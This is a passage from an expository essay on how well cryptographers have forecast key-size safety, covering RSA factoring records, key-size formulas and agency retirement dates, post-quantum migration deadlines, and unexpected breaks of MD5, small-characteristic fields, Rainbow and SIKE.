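Part of that gap was deliberate, because these were recommended key lengths as well as predictions, and 1024 bits was already far beyond anyone's reach in 1995. But the predicted rate of growth was also wrong. Schneier assumed that computing power would grow tenfold every five years, or a hundredfold per decade. By the formula, going from 1024 to 2048 bits takes about a billion times more work, so mathematicians would have had to provide the remaining factor of ten million in ten years. Doubling every decade had roughly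 held from 1983 to 1994, when the record went from 71 to 129 digits, because doubling the length of a short number adds much less work than doubling the length of a long one.

His estimates of effort were better. He wrote that factoring a 768-bit number would take 200 million MIPS-years with the programs of 1995. It would take only 100,000 if mathematicians could make the general method as fast as the special number field sieve, which works only on numbers of a convenient form, such as one less than a power of 2. The RSA-768 team later reported about 2^67 instructions (quoted in Schneier, 2010, *768-bit Number Factored*), or about 5 million MIPS-years. This was about a fortieth of his first figure and about 50 times his second. He based his recommendations on the second figure, so they erred on the safe side.

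A more modest forecast from the same period succeeded. Participants in a 1992 European workshop agreed that 1024-bit keys should protect long-term secrets through 2002, though they asked readers to treat the statement with caution.

### A straight line through the records

If the computing power available for records grows by a fixed percentage each year, its logarithm rises linearly, and so must the exponent in the running-time formula. Since ln ln n hardly changes over the range of the records, plotting the cube root of the number of digits against the year should give a nearly straight line.

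Schneier's post lists six records from 1983 to 1994. A least-squares fit to those six and RSA-155 gives

year = 12.66 × (digits)^(1/3) + 1930.6.

This line passes within a year of all seven records. Extended backwards, it gives 1968 for 27 digits, and *Factoring method chronology*, a short timeline on a Lehigh University website, lists hard 27-digit numbers as intractable in 1967. The fit uses only records up to 1999, so later records are a fair test of it.

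| Number | Digits | Date from the line | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-200 | 200 | 2004 | May 2005 | under 1 year |
| RSA-768 | 232 | 2008 | December 2009 | 1.5 years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 2010 | February 2020 | 10 years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 2012 | September 2026 | 14 years |
| Any 1024-bit RSA number | 309 | 2016 | none public by December 2026 | over 10 years |

The line was an excellent forecast for ten years, and then it failed badly. In *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms* (2000), Brent attributed the growth of the records partly to Moore's law and partly to better algorithms. A line drawn through the records does not separate the two, so forecasters cannot use it to tell when one of them stops contributing.

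Drawing the trend differently would not have helped much. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* found that records grew by roughly six digits a year between 1988 and 2009. Progress was fairly smooth, with half of the new records coming less than two years after the previous one and the largest jumps equal to about five years of average progress. If records had kept growing by six digits a year after RSA-768, they would have reached 309 digits in late 2022. They have actually grown by 2.3 digits a year since RSA-768.

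### The 1024-bit forecast of 2010

In 2007 Arjen Lenstra and several colleagues used the special number field sieve to factor a 307-digit number, almost as long as a 1024-bit RSA key. *307-Digit Number Factored* (Schneier 2007) reports that when Lenstra was asked whether the writing was on the wall for 1024-bit encryption, he answered with "an unqualified yes". He added that it had previously taken nine years to go from factoring a special number to factoring a general one of 155 digits. The same delay would have put the factoring of a general 307-digit number in 2016, but Lenstra declined to make a prediction.

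Three years later he and the rest of the RSA-768 team did make one, writing that it was "not unreasonable to expect" that a similar academic effort could factor 1024-bit RSA numbers "well within the next decade". They recommended phasing out 1024-bit keys within three to four years. They argued by analogy that academics had taken ten years to get from 512-bit numbers to 768-bit ones, which are several thousand times harder to factor, so getting to 1024 bits, a thousand times harder again, should take no longer. They also had little doubt that the matrix step for a 1024-bit number would be feasible by 2020.

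The paper also gave a lower limit, which John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted in a mailing list post, *2048-bit RSA keys* (Gilmore, 2010). The team was confident that no open academic effort like its own would factor a 1024-bit number within five years, unless something dramatic happened in factoring. They wrote that "all bets are off" after that.

The five-year limit held, but the ten-year expectation did not. "Not unreasonable to expect" has no probability attached, so the forecasters could fairly say they never promised anything. The forecast was also about what academics would be able to do, not what they would choose to do, but it failed even on that reading. Factoring RSA-250 took 2,450 core-years for sieving and 250 for the matrix, on tens of thousands of machines worldwide (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). By the formula, a 1024-bit number is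 about 200 times harder, so with the same software and processors it would have needed over half a million core-years, more than any academic group was likely to get.

The expectation was still sensible in 2010. RSA-768 was about 6,000 times as hard to factor as RSA-155. A tenfold fall in the cost of computing every five years accounts for a factor of about 115 between the two factorizations, so better programs and larger efforts must have supplied the remaining factor of 50. Reaching 1024 bits by 2020 would have required the same hardware trend to continue and programs and budgets together to contribute only another factor of 12.

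### Why the line bent

The RSA-250 team factored a number only about six times harder than RSA-768, and they had no new family of algorithms to help them. In 2010, Kleinjung and colleagues described the number field sieve as the only practical method whose running time grows more slowly than the quadratic sieve's as numbers get larger. Every record since then has used it. Records set before 2000 had benefited from the switch to this method, which could happen only once.

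Computing also got cheaper more slowly than the forecasts had assumed. By Smart and Thomé's figures, the price of finding a DES key on Amazon's machines halved every three and a half years between 2012 and 2018, rather than every 18 months. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about seven times as much computing after a decade, close to the sixfold increase in computing from RSA-768 to RSA-250. If the price had halved every 18 months, the same budget would have been enough to factor a number of about 930 bits by 2020. One rental price is weak evidence about a whole industry, but it suggests that slower hardware gains and flat spending could explain most of the bend.

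Earlier factoring records depended on rising computing power. AI Impacts found that the hardware used for them increased ten-thousand-fold, roughly in line with falling prices, but could not say how much of the progress this explained. Anyone who extends the line of records therefore also assumes that someone will keep buying the computing power this requires.

There was less reason to set factoring records after 2009. RSA Laboratories had ended its challenge in 2007, saying that the industry now understood the strength of common algorithms much better. As a result, the RSA-768 team missed a $50,000 prize, as Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reported. The prizes had been small compared with the cost of the computing, so their withdrawal probably mattered less than the change in the keys people used. US federal agencies had to stop signing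 with 1024-bit keys after 2013, and 2048-bit keys were so far out of reach that researchers would learn little about them from another record. Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, told SciTechDaily that researchers still need regular records to keep key-size recommendations up to date, but the next one came more than six years later.

Then two records arrived within 16 days. On September 3, 2026, Lu posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260", and for several days he did not explain how he had found it. Emmanuel Thomé, who had helped to factor RSA-250, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take about three times as much work as RSA-250. He called factoring it "certainly feasible", though "not exactly low-hanging fruit".

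Lu's later account contained no new mathematics. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) reports that he moved the heaviest stages of CADO-NFS, the free program behind the RSA-250 record, to graphics processors. AI coding agents helped him write and tune the code and organize the computation. Sieving became about ten times cheaper than in the best public result. The whole job took 4,900 GPU-days, including 3,813 for sieving and 467 for the matrix, and Lu priced it at about $414,000. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes the same pattern in Weis's record. Weis used Claude and ran up to 2,048 idle graphics processors for ten days.

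If the formula gives the right relative difficulty for these numbers, each graphics processor did the work of 500 to 600 of the processor cores used in 2020. Some of the necessary programming dated from 2014, when *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* reported running one demanding part of the number field sieve on a graphics card. Nobody published a record set with graphics cards for another 12 years. The 829-bit record that stood in August 2026 was therefore a poor guide to what a well-equipped group could do that month. It showed what the last serious attempt had achieved with the machines and time available in 2020.

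The same caution applies to 1024 bits. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a number of this size is 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, which implies about 900 GPU-years. At the price Lu put on his own computing, that would cost roughly $28 million. The true figure could be considerably higher, because the matrix step gets harder to spread across machines as it grows. It could also be lower, because Google DeepMind's AI agents found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). A large AI company or a government could pay $28 million, though that would cover factoring only one key.

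## Key-size formulas and official retirement dates

An engineer choosing a key for a new system has to decide before the next factoring record is set. She needs to know how many bits to use and until what date the key should stay secure. In the 1990s cryptographers began to publish tables that gave both, and standards bodies then turned such tables into rules.

In January 1996 Matt Blaze and six co-authors, including Diffie, Rivest, Schneier and Wiener, published *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*. According to Lenstra, the paper recommended keys of at least 90 bits for new secret-key ciphers that had to protect data for 20 years, until 2016. A 90-bit key is 34 bits longer than a DES key, which allows about 17 billion times as many keys. Lenstra's own formula required only 79 bits for 2016, so he considered the advice conservative and safe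 to follow. The recommendation applied only to secret-key ciphers and did not cover RSA key lengths.

### The Lenstra-Verheul formula

Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), calculated sizes for ciphers, RSA and other public-key schemes from one set of assumptions. They wrote that they did "not aim to predict the future", only to give sizes that would be adequate if current trends continued. Their main assumptions were:

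- DES protected businesses well enough until 1982, the year of its first scheduled review.
- The computing power and memory that a dollar buys double every 18 months.
- Attackers' budgets double every ten years, roughly as the US gross national product had done since 1975.
- Nobody finds a faster attack on a good cipher than trying every key.
- Better methods halve the work of factoring a given number every 18 months.

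For a cipher about as fast as DES, the key needed in year y is then

bits = 56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10).

Over the 44 years from 1982 to 2026, cheaper computing adds 44 × 12/18, or 29.3 bits, and larger budgets add 4.4. Added to DES's 56 bits, these give 89.7, which rounds up to 90. The 29.3 bits exactly offset the fall in computing prices, so the cost of an attack grows only with budgets. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that hardware to find a DES key in one day cost at least $40 million in 1982, and that hardware to find a 90-bit key in one day would cost at least $841 million in 2026.

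The RSA calculation starts from the 512-bit number factored in 1999, which took less than 10,000 MIPS-years. Breaking DES in software took about 500,000 MIPS-years. Doubling that 33.7 times gives the effort a safe key must withstand in 2026, which is 7 × 10^15 MIPS-years, or 700 billion times the effort spent on the 512-bit number. Better methods should also make factoring 2^18, or 260,000, times easier between 1999 and 2026. A safe key for 2026 must therefore be about 2 × 10^17 times harder to factor with 1999 methods than a 512-bit one. A key that hard to factor needs 2,236 bits, according to the running-time formula for the number field sieve.

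Lenstra and Verheul checked the assumed rate of progress by recalculating the table from older factorizations, of a 100-digit number in 1988 and of RSA-129 in 1994, and the table hardly changed. This was good evidence that the rate had held until 1999, but it could not show that the rate would continue.

Other assumptions were matters of judgment, and readers could change them. A company that had trusted DES until 1995 could use the cipher size listed for 13 years before its target date. The sizes also depended on whether "equally secure" meant equal computing work or equal equipment cost. A factoring attack needs ordinary computers with plenty of memory, whereas a key search can use cheap special chips. Lenstra and Verheul priced a bare computer at $100 and estimated that work on such machines cost 2,600 times as much as on special chips. Using equal equipment cost therefore reduced the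 RSA key for 2026 from 2,236 bits to 1,792. They advised taking the factor of 2,600 "with a large grain of salt".

Lenstra and Verheul had no steady trend to extend for elliptic-curve schemes, whose security depends on discrete logarithms among the points of a curve, because attacks on well-chosen curves had barely improved since 1978. They therefore gave two key sizes for each year. For 2026, these were 170 bits if attacks did not improve and 205 bits if they improved as fast as factoring. The best general attack that Smart and Thomé described in 2021 was still of the same kind, so the smaller size held up for at least two decades.

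### Lenstra's revision

In 2004 Lenstra simplified the model by dropping the growth in budgets, which left 56 + 2(y − 1982)/3 bits for a cipher, or 86 bits for 2026. He also replaced the 1999 factorization with a design for a special machine that would cost about $1 million and factor a 1024-bit number in a year. This put the cost of breaking a 1024-bit key in 2004 at no more than 400 million dollar-days. He still assumed that cheaper hardware and better methods would each halve the cost of factoring a given number every 18 months. Together they would halve it every nine months, which he called the "double Moore factoring law".

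Both changes shortened the recommended RSA keys. Without budget growth, the original formula would have given about 2,050 bits for 2026, and the new starting point reduced this further.

| Protection until | Lenstra and Verheul, 2001 | Lenstra, 2004 (prudent) | Lenstra, 2004 (optimistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,369 bits | 1,153 bits | 1,112 bits |
| 2020 | 1,881 bits | 1,569 bits | 1,387 bits |
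| 2030 | 2,493 bits | 2,064 bits | 1,698 bits |
| 2040 | 3,214 bits | 2,645 bits | 2,048 bits |
| 2050 | 4,047 bits | 3,314 bits | 2,439 bits |

The first model rated 1024-bit keys adequate until 2002 and 2048-bit keys until 2022. Lenstra later extended these dates to 2006 and 2030 (or 2040). Revising the starting point and the budget assumption was enough to move the 2048-bit date by eight years or more, even though RSA itself had not become weaker or stronger in between.

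### What the agencies recommended

In its official tables, NIST instead matches each RSA size to a fixed security level, treating 2048-bit RSA as equal to a 112-bit cipher and 3072-bit RSA as equal to a 128-bit one. It then sets a date until which each level is acceptable. Lenstra and Verheul objected to a similar set of fixed pairs that NIST was then considering. They argued that if factoring kept improving while attacks on ciphers did not, the RSA sizes would have to grow much faster to remain equivalent.

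NIST's 2005 guidance on key management, SP 800-57, accepted 1024-bit RSA through 2010 and 2048-bit RSA through 2030. Many users were not ready in 2010. SP 800-131A, published in 2011, let federal agencies keep signing with 1024-bit keys through 2013 at their own risk, and set the same deadline for signing with SHA-1.

European bodies, including the German and French national cybersecurity agencies (BSI and ANSSI) and the ECRYPT series of research projects, published their own tables. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) compares their requirements for 2026.

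| Source | Period covered | Cipher key | RSA key | Hash output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenstra and Verheul, 2001 | 2026 | 90 bits | 2,236 (or 1,792) bits | 180 bits |
| Lenstra, 2004 | 2026 | 86 bits | 1,855 (or 1,569) bits | 171 bits |
| NIST, 2020 | 2019–2030 | 112 bits | 2,048 bits | 224 bits |
| ANSSI, 2014 | 2021–2030 | 128 bits | 2,048 bits | 256 bits |
| BSI, 2020 | 2023–2026 | 128 bits | 3,000 bits | 256 bits |
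| ECRYPT, 2018 | 2018–2028 | 128 bits | 3,072 bits | 256 bits |

1024-bit RSA and SHA-1's 160-bit output fall short of the recommended sizes in all of these tables. ECRYPT still listed both sizes in 2018, but only as "legacy", which Smart and Thomé explain as sizes in current use that people should retire as soon as possible, though not urgently.

The sources disagree widely about RSA key sizes. One lists 1,569 bits as sufficient for 2026 and another lists 3,072, although by the running-time formula a 3,072-bit number is about 20 billion times harder to factor. Much of the difference comes from how much security each source required. Lenstra required the protection that DES gave in 1982, while ECRYPT wanted RSA to match a 128-bit cipher. ANSSI combined 128-bit cipher keys with 2,048-bit RSA, which NIST rates at only 112 bits, so even agencies that agreed on cipher strength disagreed on the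 RSA key size to use with it.

### How the dates turned out

No one has publicly factored an RSA key of a recommended size before its retirement date. The table below compares the last year Lenstra and Verheul considered each size adequate with the year someone publicly factored a number of that size.

| RSA size | Adequate until | Publicly factored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1986 | 1999 | 13 years |
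| 663 bits | 1991 | 2005 | 14 years |
| 768 bits | 1994 | 2009 | 15 years |
| 829 bits | 1996 | 2020 | 24 years |
| 896 bits | 1998 | 2026 | 28 years |
| 1024 bits | 2002 | none by December 2026 | over 24 years |

Only the 1024-bit date was a forecast, since the others had already passed when the paper appeared. The gaps are still informative, because all but one of the factorizations came after the paper. If public factoring had advanced at the assumed rate, the gap would have stayed at about 13 years. It stayed near that level for a decade and then doubled.

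NIST's retirement dates have left a similar margin. Thirteen years after agencies had to stop signing with 1024-bit keys, factoring one would still cost roughly $28 million at the prices of the 2026 records. A 2048-bit key is about a billion times harder to factor by the formula, so the same methods would cost tens of quadrillions of dollars.

The record for SHA-1 is worse. In 2004 Lenstra rated it at its full strength of 80 bits and thought it reasonable to expect this to hold "for the foreseeable future". By his formula, 80 bits would be adequate until 2018. Within a year, Wang and her colleagues found an attack that took about 2^69 steps, and by the same formula 69 bits had been adequate only until mid-2001. The first public collision came in February 2017, before Lenstra's date but three years after NIST's. Lenstra and Verheul's original table had given an earlier date, 2013, for a 160-bit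 hash.

Lenstra had attached the condition that SHA-1 remain unbroken, and the 2001 paper similarly assumed that users would abandon any cipher or hash function once someone found a faster attack on it. That assumption left the most dangerous case out of the model, in which people keep using an algorithm after such an attack. This happened with SHA-1, as browser makers waited until 2017 to reject most SHA-1 certificates, 12 years after the first attack.

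Users of RSA were slower still. Lenstra and Verheul calculated that nobody should have relied on 512-bit keys after 1986, but web servers were still using them after the 1999 factorization. Export rules contributed to the delay by discouraging the longer keys that cryptographers recommended. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on exports of sensitive technology, companies could sell products with RSA keys of up to 512 bits without a license, and the international version of the software that secured web connections used 512-bit keys.

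The margin for cipher keys depends on the attacker's budget. Lenstra and Verheul's formula gives 86 bits for 2020. Machines that tested cipher keys as fast as the Bitcoin network computed hashes that year would find an 86-bit key in six days on average. Bitcoin's chips cannot test cipher keys, and few attackers could afford to build that many chips that can, so 86 bits was probably still enough for ordinary commercial secrets. But a government willing to build on the scale of the Bitcoin industry could have found an 86-bit key.

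### Whether a safe date proves anything

A skeptic can object that this test is too easy, because anyone who recommends long enough keys will never see one broken. If a standards body had required 15,360-bit RSA in 1996, it would have a perfect record, but that record would not be evidence of its ability to forecast. And if a body retires a key size early, a break years later cannot count against it.

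The objection is right about the dates, and it is a reason not to treat NIST's record as evidence of foresight. But choosing longer keys for safety makes RSA slower. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that tripling the length of an RSA key makes encrypting or checking a signature 9 times slower, and decrypting or signing 27 times slower. By the same rule, going from 1,024 to 15,360 bits makes signing more than 3,000 times slower. A recommended key length is therefore useful only if it is both safe and reasonably short.

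The assumptions behind the dates were much less accurate than the dates themselves. At the assumed rate, better methods would have made factoring about 110 times easier between RSA-768 and RSA-250. The RSA-250 team factored a number about six times harder with 1.35 times as many core-years, so each core-year accomplished about 4.4 times as much. Some of that improvement must have come from faster processors.

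Lenstra's estimate for 1024-bit keys missed by far more. If the cost of factoring one had halved every nine months from 400 million dollar-days in 2004, it would have fallen to about 0.6 dollar-days by 2026, and a $600 computer could do it in about a minute and a half. Judging from the 2026 records, it would take about 900 years on one graphics processor. If each processor, with its share of the server, costs $30,000 (an assumption), that is about 10 billion dollar-days, more than ten billion times the projected cost. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lenstra, because he started from a special machine that nobody is publicly known to have built and that would be cheaper to run than graphics processors, but no plausible saving from special hardware would close a gap that large. He also warned that his figures were "today's best estimates that may have to be revised tomorrow".

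Dollar-days also conceal how little it can cost to rent the computing for an attack. Eric Lu priced his computing for RSA-260 at about $84 a day per processor. At that rate and the same assumed purchase price, the 40 million dollar-days that Lenstra considered adequate would rent for a little over $110,000, which is about what the first SHA-1 collision cost. By Lenstra's standard, SHA-1 was close to the limit in 2017, as his formula had predicted, although his model had left out the kind of attack that was used. In 1982 an attacker would have had to buy a $40 million machine and run it for a day. By 2017 anyone with $100,000 could rent the equivalent, so a standard based on the price of equipment no longer kept out small attackers.

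The RSA dates held because Lenstra and Verheul expected attackers' hardware and mathematics to improve faster than they did, and both errors favored the defender. This kind of key-size formula is a poor guide to when a break will happen but is more useful for deciding what to buy, as long as someone keeps watching for attacks it leaves out.

### Acting without a date

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a rule for organizations that must decide when to replace their public-key cryptography but do not know when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the organization needs to migrate to new schemes, and z the number of years until someone can break the old ones. The organization has a problem if

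x + y > z.

The two terms on the left are added because an attacker can store encrypted messages and decrypt them later. A message sent on the last day before the migration ends, y years from now, must stay secret for another x years.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 15 years and needs 10 years, from 2026 to 2036, to replace its systems. The last record it encrypts with the old scheme must stay secret until 2051. If a code-breaking machine appears in 2046, z is 20 and the sum on the left is 25, which is five years too long. An attacker who has stored the hospital's traffic can then read every record encrypted from 2031 to 2036 before its 15 years are over. The hospital cannot change z, and the law may fix x, but it could avoid the loss by replacing its systems in five years instead of ten.

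To use the rule, the hospital only has to decide whether it can dismiss the chance of such a machine before 2051, not whether the machine will arrive in 2040 or 2046. Two experts who disagree by a decade about the most likely date may both tell the hospital to start now. Mosca has also published probabilities for z, but a rough upper limit on the acceptable risk is often enough to decide.

Signatures are usually less urgent. An attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2046 cannot use them to log in to a system in 2036, so for most such uses x is close to zero and the condition is only that y be smaller than z. (Contracts and land records, whose signatures must remain convincing for decades, are exceptions.)

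The inequality leaves out the cost of migrating and the possibility that the replacement is weak. One way to guard against a weak replacement is a hybrid system, which combines an old scheme with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. According to NIST, as reported in EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), hybrids can help during the transition but add complexity, costs and security risks.

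### The 2030 and 2035 dates

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), also known as IR 8547, gives NIST's latest retirement dates. Under the final version, published in October 2026, NIST will deprecate public-key schemes that a quantum computer could break after 2030, meaning that people may still use them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. NIST's earlier dates required users to replace short keys with longer ones. As Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, the new dates apply to RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size, because a longer key offers little protection against a quantum computer.

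The most sensitive federal systems have less time. An executive order of June 2026 requires them to use post-quantum cryptography for establishing shared keys by December 31, 2030, and for digital signatures by December 31, 2031, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). The earlier deadline for shared keys fits Mosca's rule, since stored messages are already at risk and most signatures are not. NIST said the deadlines "leave little margin". Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare plan to finish their migrations in 2029.

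Like NIST's earlier dates, these are policy choices, not forecasts. Nobody had built a code-breaking quantum computer when NIST published the report, and the 2035 goal comes from an earlier presidential memorandum. NIST released the first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and it estimates that bringing the new algorithms into all the technology people use could take 10 to 20 years. Counted from then, the work would finish between 2034 and 2044, so the 2035 goal is near the optimistic end of NIST's estimate.

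Federal agencies have been slow to prepare. EconoTimes reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits them for Congress, examined 24 in October 2026 and found that none had fully carried out the three preparatory steps it reviewed. Some lacked cryptography expertise or a complete inventory of their systems, and others lacked a process for funding the migration or a plan for testing the new schemes.

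Along with the order on encryption, President Trump signed another directing a "national effort" toward a useful quantum computer (Kelley, 2026, *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use*). In Mosca's terms, the first order is meant to shorten y, and the second may shorten z. An agency that keeps using RSA until the end of 2035 for data that must stay secret for ten years is relying on nobody having a quantum computer that can break RSA before the end of 2045.

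## Unforeseen attacks and secret knowledge

The key-size formulas treat mathematical progress as a steady trend, so they don't account for unforeseen attacks, which break a scheme through a new method rather than faster machines or gradual refinement of a known method. Since 2004, such attacks have broken several schemes that experts considered sound. Nobody has predicted when one would occur, though it may be possible to estimate how often they happen. The published record is also incomplete, because intelligence agencies look for the same attacks and seldom announce what they find.

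### MD5

MD5 has a 128-bit output, so finding a collision by random trial should take about 2^64 attempts. Michael Wiener, who had designed the DES search chip a year earlier, and his colleague Paul van Oorschot estimated the cost of such a search in 1994. Storing every output for comparison would have taken about 300 billion gigabytes of memory. In their design, each chip fed its output back in as the next input and reported only outputs that began with 36 zero bits. Two chips that reached the same value would compute identical values afterward, so both would eventually report the same output and reveal the collision. A $10 million machine with 350,000 chips would find a collision in 24 days on average. The journal version, *Parallel Collision Search with Cryptanalytic Applications* (1999), lowered the estimate to 21 days.

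The 1994 design works out to 240 million dollar-days per collision. With costs halving every 18 months, that would have fallen to about 2.4 million by August 2004, when Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented MD5 collisions at the Crypto conference. Each collision had taken just over an hour on a multiprocessor IBM server (Swimmer and Poritz 2004). Assuming the server cost $1 million, each one cost about 45,000 dollar-days, roughly a fiftieth of the projection. The method soon needed only a few hours of processor time. On a $1,000 computer, five hours come to about 200 dollar-days, or about a ten-thousandth of the projection.

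Wang's team chose two messages that differed in a few selected places, worked out how those differences would spread through MD5's 64 steps, and adjusted the messages until the differences cancelled out at the end. Against HAVAL-128, a relative of MD5, the same approach needed 2^6, or 64, calculations, instead of the 2^64 needed for a random search.

Before Wang's announcement, a website called md5crk.com had set out to recruit volunteers for a brute-force search for an MD5 collision, much as others had done for RSA-129. Dobbertin's partial collision of 1996 turned out to be a better guide to MD5's future than the difficulty of computing 2^64 hashes, although it didn't show when a full collision would be found.

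### Discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic

The earlier example of a discrete logarithm used remainders after division by 7. Mathematicians can do similar arithmetic with polynomials whose coefficients are remainders, such as 0 and 1. If there are p possible coefficients and each polynomial has n of them, the resulting field has p^n elements, and p is called its characteristic. Fields with p = 2 or 3 suit computer hardware well. From 2000 onward, designers of pairing-based cryptography also became interested in them. Pairing-based cryptography allows new kinds of scheme, such as encrypting a message to a person's name or email address.

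The running time of the best attacks on a field with N elements has the form

L(α) = exp(c × (ln N)^α × (ln ln N)^(1−α)),

where c is a constant. At α = 1 the work grows exponentially with the length of N, and at α = 0 only as a fixed power of it. Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel (2016), in *Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic*, trace how α fell. An analysis by Leonard Adleman in 1979 gave 1/2. Don Coppersmith reached 1/3 for binary fields in 1984, and α then stayed at 1/3 for nearly thirty years. In 2013 Antoine Joux brought it down to about 1/4. Within months, Barbulescu, Gaudry and colleagues (2013), in *A quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithm in finite fields of small characteristic*, described a method that takes about n^(log n) steps for an n-bit field, which grows more slowly than L(α) for any α above zero.

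Older methods, like the factoring sieves, search through many values for the rare smooth ones. The new methods use an identity to produce smooth values directly. With coefficients taken modulo 3, x³ − x equals x(x − 1)(x − 2), and over any field with q elements, x^q − x likewise splits into q factors of degree 1. Substituting other expressions for x gives many relations with almost no searching. To find a particular logarithm, the attacker then rewrites it in terms of logarithms of polynomials of half the degree, and repeats. Ten halvings are enough to get from degree 1,000 to degree 1. The number of polynomials multiplies at each halving, but the total stays manageable because there are so few halvings. The 2013 analysis relied on unproven assumptions, but Kleinjung and Wesolowski (2019), in *Discrete logarithms in quasi-polynomial time in finite fields of fixed characteristic*, proved that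 an algorithm this fast exists.

Even specialists who knew about the new algorithms misjudged their effect. Four researchers analyzed two curves proposed for pairings at the 128-bit security level. They concluded that the first was unaffected and that the second still had 94.6 bits of security. In *Breaking '128-bit Secure' Supersingular Binary Curves*, Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel (2014) found that the first had about 59 bits, and they broke the second completely. For the first curve, the earlier estimate of the work needed to break it was too high by a factor of 2^69, or about 6 × 10^20.

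The attacks did not extend to well-chosen elliptic curves, which fits a forecast Victor Miller made when he proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1986. He argued that index calculus, the family of methods that includes Coppersmith's, "is not likely to work on elliptic curves". The curves broken in 2014 were vulnerable because a pairing moves their discrete logarithms into a finite field, where index calculus does work. For well-chosen curves, Miller's forecast has held for 40 years. In *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?*, Bernstein (2025) judges that elliptic-curve discrete logarithms have kept their security level much better than the alternatives. Miller's forecast was narrow and he gave mathematical reasons for it, which may be why it lasted longer than general confidence in an old problem.

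### Rainbow and SIKE

In 2016 NIST announced a public competition to choose post-quantum standards. Rainbow, a signature scheme that Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed in 2005, became one of three signature finalists. At its lowest security level, a public key consists of 64 quadratic expressions in 96 unknowns. The secret key includes a set of inputs that make all 64 expressions equal zero, and anyone who finds one of these inputs can work out the rest of the key.

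Large systems of quadratic equations are hard to solve, while linear ones are easy. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) showed how to get linear equations from Rainbow's quadratic ones. If P(y) = y² and x is a fixed number, then P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y) = 2xy, which is linear in y. The same subtraction turns Rainbow's 64 quadratic expressions into 64 linear ones. For about one random choice of x in 15, some hidden input makes all 64 equal zero. The attacker therefore assumes they are zero, uses them to eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns, and solves the original equations for the rest. One attempt took 3 hours and 32 minutes on a laptop, so a full attack took 53 hours on average.

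Beullens estimated that the attack would take about 2^61 elementary logic operations, compared with 2^123 for the best earlier attack. The Rainbow team had slightly enlarged the keys for the final round, but he estimated that this multiplied the work by only 2^8, so the same laptop would need a year and a half. The attack reduced the higher security levels by 20 to 27 bits, but breaking them remained far from feasible.

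SIKE, whose security fell further, was based on SIDH, a key-exchange method that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. In SIDH, Alice starts from a public elliptic curve, follows a secret path of small isogenies (maps between curves that preserve the addition of points), and publishes the curve she reaches. An attacker who knows only the two curves has to find a path between them. At SIKE's lowest security level, which uses a 434-bit prime p, the best general attack took about p^(1/4), or 2^108, steps. But for Alice and Bob to arrive at the same secret, each also had to publish where their secret map sends certain points.

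Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, showed how to combine those points with a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The attacker guesses a small part of Bob's path and uses the guess to build a map between two-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. The result splits into two elliptic curves if the guess is right, and almost never does if it is wrong. The attacker can therefore test the path one small part at a time. At the lowest security level, Bob's path has 137 steps with about three choices at each, or some 10^65 possible routes, but the attacker can find the right one in only a few hundred tests.

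NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of the competition on July 5, 2022. On July 30, Doge Protocol's *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), a message to NIST's public mailing list, relayed the news that the attack had recovered a key at the lowest security level in 62 minutes on one processor core. By April 2023, Castryck and Decru could recover a key at that level in ten minutes and one at the highest level in three and a quarter hours.

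SIKE's supporters had cited its age as evidence of its security. Costello, in *The Case for SIKE*, marked the tenth anniversary of SIDH with arguments in its defense and announced $55,000 in prizes for breaking two small versions. The 2022 attack broke those in about four and six minutes. Much of the decade's scrutiny had gone to a related problem, finding a path between two curves. Kutas (2022), in *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems*, observed that most of the analysis listed on SIKE's website dealt only with this problem, and that its difficulty was not enough to make SIKE secure. *Breaking SIKE* (2023) cites work from 2017 and 2020 showing that the extra points SIDH publishes gave away the secret when Alice's and Bob's parameters were very unequal. The path problem remains hard, and isogeny schemes that do not publish such points survived.

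| Scheme | Best attack before | New attack | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 2^64 hashes | about an hour on a server (2004) | partial collision, 1996 |
| Pairing curve rated at 128 bits | 2^128 steps | 2^59 steps (2014) | faster algorithms, 2013 |
| Rainbow, lowest level | 2^123 operations | 2^61 operations (2022) | weaker attacks during the competition |
| SIKE, lowest level | about 2^108 steps | 62 minutes on one core (2022) | attacks on unequal parameters, 2017 |

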